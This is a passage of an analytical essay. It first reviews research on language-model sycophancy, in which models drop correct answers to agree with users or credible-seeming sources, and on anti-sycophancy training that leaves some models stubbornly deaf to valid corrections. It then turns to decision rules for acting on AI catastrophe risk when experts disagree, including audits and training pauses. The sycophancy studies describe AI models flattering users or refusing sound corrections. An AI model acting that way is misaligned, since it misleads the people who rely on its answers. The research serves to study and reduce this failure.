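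Kumaran and his colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying its first answer when that answer was visible. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then showed it the wrong answer as if it were the model's own. The model corrected the answer 74.5 per cent of the time. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that language models can't test or withdraw their own statements, though it doesn't show that they understand those statements.

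The adviser in this experiment was another model, so a wish to please the user can't easily explain why Gemma deferred. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this explanation directly on four newer models: two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer, and varied the source of the claim. The models followed experts, textbooks and search tools more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly sided with the source. It made little difference whether the reply would go to the user or only to a private grader.

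Shapira and his colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mainly a failure of the useful ability to revise an answer in response to new information. A sycophantic model gives too much weight to the user's unsupported assertion. This account is convincing for factual questions like theirs, but it may not explain why a model praises a bad poem.

### What a changed answer shows

How often a model changes its answer is a crude measure of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that it does not separate how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a user's claim divides two models' odds on their original answers by three. A model that began 90 per cent confident will fall to 75 per cent and keep its answer, while one that began at 70 per cent will fall to about 44 per cent and change it. The second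 looks more sycophantic, although both gave the claim the same weight.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive sycophancy, in which a model gives up a right answer for a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, in which it does the reverse. Its tests use invented arguments and citations in both directions, so a model that becomes more accurate may just have been lucky that the user pushed it toward the right answer. Shapira and his colleagues therefore judge a change by the evidence the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct.

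*BASIL* (2025) uses a Bayesian test that doesn't require a known right answer, so it can cover disputed or uncertain questions. The test measures how far a model's confidence departs from what its other probabilities imply, and separates this from a rational response to what the user has said. However, a consistent model could pass the test even if it badly misjudges how reliable users are.

An uninformative challenge can also help by making a model check its work, if the model has room to reason before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how long a reply the model may write. A model that reworks the problem gets new evidence about its answer, much as you do when you add up a restaurant bill again.

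### Developers' rules and the risk of stubbornness

AI developers ask their models to be honest rather than agreeable. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to change their position solely to agree with a user, and not to let the facts in an answer depend on how the user phrases the question. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for tact without dishonesty, and for confidence that matches the evidence.

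Neither company's rule specifies how much a model should change its position. Anthropic's fits the formula well, because a knowledgeable user's opinion is part of the evidence. OpenAI's rule also allows a model to treat that opinion as evidence, since it forbids changing position "solely" to agree. But if a doctor phrases a question in a way that reveals her own diagnosis, a model that strictly followed the rule about phrasing would ignore that diagnosis.

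One training method comes close to that strict reading. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers take a question, add a sentence in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer, and train the model to respond as it did to the original question. This is reasonable when the user gives no sign of knowing the subject, but a model that learned to respond this way to everyone would give an expert's opinion no weight.

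There is evidence that some training does make models stubborn. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 questions that models had first got wrong. A simulated user then suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure. Models given ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of these corrections. Models trained with a method that rewarded good reasoning accepted 65 to 80 per cent and still resisted wrong suggestions well.

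A perfectly rational model wouldn't accept every correction from an unsure user, since it can't tell in advance which of its answers are wrong. But the large difference between the two methods suggests that ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to distrust users in general. Those models were small and are now old.

Shapira and his colleagues found a similar trade-off in newer models without any extra training. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 was less sycophantic partly because it was less responsive to suggestions from any source. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less responsive to reliable sources, and so did disabling a small set of the weights that support sycophancy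 in open models.

Developers may be able to reduce sycophancy without making models stubborn. The fine-tuning methods in *BASIL* reward a model for revising its view as far as the evidence warrants, and they reduced both its sycophancy and its errors in updating. To find out whether a method works, developers need to test models with users who are right as well as users who are wrong, because a model that never changes its answer will get a perfect score if every user in the test is wrong.

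## Acting while experts disagree about a catastrophe

When experts disagree about a risk, you can suspend judgment about who is right, but you still have to act, just as a doctor does when her colleagues can't tell whether surgery or medication is better. A government that can't decide whether to regulate AI leaves it unregulated in the meantime.

You can settle on a credence between two others, but there is often no action in between. For example, a company either starts training a model this month or doesn't. However, two people with very different credences may still favour the same action.

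### One measure and several rules

Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate of this risk was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The measure would therefore cut the risk by 2 percentage points on the concerned group's estimate and by 0.012 percentage points on the sceptics'. However bad you think the catastrophe would be, the measure is worth about 167 times as much on the first estimate as on the second.

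Suppose the catastrophe would be as bad as losing $1,000 trillion. This amount is arbitrary, but changing it would scale every row of the table by the same factor.

| Probability used | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| The concerned group's 20% | $20 trillion |
| The sceptics' 0.12% | $120 billion |
| Linear average, about 10% | $10 trillion |
| Geometric pool, about 1.7% | $1.7 trillion |
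| Multiplicative pool, about 0.03% | $30 billion |

The standard approach is to pool the estimates into one probability and choose the option with the best expected value. The main objection is that the choice depends too heavily on the pooling rule. At a cost of $3 trillion, the measure is worth adopting if you average the estimates but not if you pool them geometrically.

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg add in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* that averaging discards information about how much experts disagree. If the average is 10 per cent, you would make the same choice as if every expert had put the risk at 10 per cent. A defender of expected value could answer that you should make the same choice if your credence really is 10 per cent. But people whose credence rests on such a wide split have good reason to doubt that it is the right number.

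### Keeping a range of probabilities

You could instead keep the whole range of estimates. Under a rule called maximin expected utility, you work out how well each option would do on the least favourable probability in the range, then choose the option that does best. Without the measure, the worst expected loss is 20 per cent of $1,000 trillion, or $200 trillion. With it, the worst is $180 trillion plus the cost of the measure. Under this rule, you would therefore pay up to $20 trillion, the same amount as if you had ignored the sceptics' estimates.

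The main objection to maximin is that it bases the decision entirely on the most alarming estimate. If you widened the range to include Yampolskiy's 99 per cent, you would have to pay up to $99 trillion. Roussos and colleagues note that, with a wide range, rules like this can make insurers so cautious that they would stop selling much of today's hurricane insurance.

Maximin doesn't always favour precaution, either. Suppose someone estimates that the measure would add 5 percentage points to the risk, because a less careful country would take the lead in AI. The worst-case risk with the measure is then 23 per cent, so maximin implies rejecting it even if it is free.

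The confidence approach, which the economist Brian Hill developed, is meant to be less extreme. In *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013), the guiding idea is that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confident you must be in a probability judgment before you rely on it. Roussos and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. List claims about the probability, from precise ones to vague ones. You can't be more confident in a precise claim than in a vaguer one that includes it.
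2. Sort the claims into levels, such as low, medium and high confidence.
3. Decide how much is at stake, and how much confidence a decision with those stakes requires.
4. Take the narrowest range that meets this requirement and apply a rule such as maximin to it.

They illustrate it with an insurer who has ten models of the chance that a hurricane will strike Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The models' estimates range from 0.61 to 0.92 per cent, with a weighted average of 0.72. For a policy that pays out $100,000, the average gives a minimum price of $5,720. An insurer with fairly high stakes and moderate caution uses the range from the five best models, 0.68 to 0.76 per cent, and charges at least $5,760. Some underwriters double the average to be safe, which raises the price to $6,440.

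The approach works well here because the insurer can be cautious without planning for the most extreme model. It helps much less with extinction. In the simplest version, the stakes depend only on the worst possible outcome, so any decision that affects the risk of extinction requires high confidence. If only the full range from 0.12 to 20 per cent meets that standard, you are back to paying up to $20 trillion. Other ways of measuring stakes might avoid this, but people who disagree about AI will probably also disagree about which measure to use.

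Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, allows that you may have no settled preference when your confidence falls short of what the stakes require. This seems to fit the example. A measure that costs less than $120 billion is worth adopting on either group's estimate, and one that costs more than $20 trillion isn't worth adopting on either. If the cost is in between, the experts' estimates alone don't determine whether to adopt the measure.

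### Precaution

Precautionary rules are meant to avoid the argument about probabilities. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid a risky activity until its supporters have shown it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including inaction, because every option carries some risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medical research, a ban on AI will also lead to deaths, and nobody can show that the ban is safe.

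The Rio version survives this objection but doesn't help much. Both groups can accept it and still disagree about every measure that costs between $120 billion and $20 trillion, because they disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

The best argument for precaution is that we can't correct every mistake. If we delay AI unnecessarily, people will die who could have lived, but humanity can change course later, which it can't do after extinction. This is a good reason to give extinction a great deal of weight, but it doesn't make a tiny probability of extinction any larger.

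### Waiting for more information

When experts disagree, one reason to wait is to find out which side is right. Suppose you think the two groups' estimates are equally likely to be correct, and the measure costs $3 trillion. If you adopt it now, you can expect a net benefit of about $7.1 trillion. If you could first find out which estimate was correct, you would adopt the measure only if it was 20 per cent, and would gain $17 trillion half the time, or $8.5 trillion on average. Finding out first is therefore worth about $1.4 trillion.

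But this assumes that the measure will work just as well later. If it would lose more than about 14 per cent of its effect while you waited, it is better to adopt it now. Waiting is most dangerous when the harm could occur before you have the answer, or when the activity you might restrict gets harder to restrict every year.

Information is also worthless for a decision if it can't change what you do. For example, the best crux from the adversarial collaboration was whether evaluators would find certain dangerous abilities in AI models by the end of 2030. Yael's estimate of the risk would be 30.5 per cent if they did and 19.4 if they didn't, so she would pay $3 trillion for the measure either way. Blake's estimate would be at most 0.22 per cent, so he would refuse either way. Learning the result first would matter to Yael only for far more expensive measures. If a measure cost $25 trillion,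 the result would be worth about $1.7 trillion to her, because she would adopt the measure only if the evaluators found these abilities.

Both sides can argue for waiting, since one may want to delay regulation and the other the technology. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium lasted less than a year, ending in February 1975 with a conference at Asilomar that produced guidelines for resuming the work. A pause in AI might be much harder to arrange, since it would have to include rival companies and countries.

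### When the most optimistic person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg 2016) is about the problem that arises when any one member of a group can act alone. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country's judgment determines the outcome for everyone.

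A harmful project can go ahead even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased. In a simple model, a project's true value is −1, so it shouldn't go ahead. Each actor estimates the value independently, with a typical error of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. A single actor will wrongly act about 16 per cent of the time.

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
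| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

When each actor can go ahead alone, adding actors makes a mistake more likely, because whether anyone goes ahead depends only on the highest estimate. By contrast, Condorcet's jury theorem shows that adding independent judges can make a majority more reliable. If the five actors took a majority vote and respected the result, the chance of going ahead would fall from 58 to about 3 per cent.

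Actors who can't communicate can still protect themselves by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad projects are equally common, each of four actors should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. In the example, that cuts the chance of a mistake from 50 to about 9 per cent. They also suggest that actors "comply in action, defy in thought", deferring to the group in what they do but not in what they believe. A steadfast philosopher could accept this, since it doesn't require anyone to become less confident in their own view.

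The same problem arises in reverse when any one actor can block a project. If the project's true value is +1 and each of five actors has a veto, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly stop it. Giving every worried expert a veto over AI would therefore replace a bias towards action with a bias against it.

A common objection is that history seems to favour people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, a concession that *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. But they reply that we may remember the successes more readily than the failures. The record is also a poor guide to extinction, since nobody would survive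 to learn from it.

The model overstates the problem if the actors tend to make the same mistakes. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of going ahead would still be 16 per cent. It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. A vote among AI companies could underrepresent such people, because those who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are unlikely to found an AI company.

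The model leaves out competition between AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company may be reluctant to slow down unless the others do. A company could then go ahead even if it agreed with everyone else about the danger.

### What both sides can accept

In the example, both groups should accept any measure that costs less than $120 billion. That is 0.6 per cent of what the concerned group thinks the measure is worth, so agreeing only on cheap measures leaves most of the disagreement unresolved. A more expensive measure can still appeal to both groups if it has other benefits. Better computer security, for example, protects a company from thieves even if AI never threatens anyone's life.

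Outside audits are a current example. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are partly meant to ensure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which someone can want even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

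Audits also produce information, but only if the auditors can find problems and someone acts on them. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So the accord shows that people with very different views can agree on audits, but it does not yet show that the audits will reduce the risk.

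Anthropic's delayed training run was a bigger sacrifice for a single company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) quotes a passage explaining that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

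Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, is less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026), the group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this figure may be slightly too low. The estimate doesn't count any gains in security and alignment at Anthropic, which were the main purpose of the delay.

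Lifland is more hopeful about waiting periods, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. The table shows two estimates of how long such periods would delay very advanced AI.

| Waiting period | Lifland: AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
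|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's own model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their similar results aren't independent confirmation. They point out that Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two.

Amodei thinks an AI pause is neither feasible nor desirable, while Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown. Yet both support mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Because both are worried about AI, their agreement doesn't show that sceptics would support these measures.

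Sceptics may be more willing to accept a limit that ends once a safety problem is solved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond certain limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Anyone who thinks monitoring will be easy should expect a short delay, and anyone who thinks it will be hard should see more need for one. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call a simple version of this good but not as good as other proposals, partly because companies could game the measurement it relies on.

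A shared limit would also mean that no company had to slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) that earlier voluntary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify. He added that companies must use the extra time to put serious controls in place.
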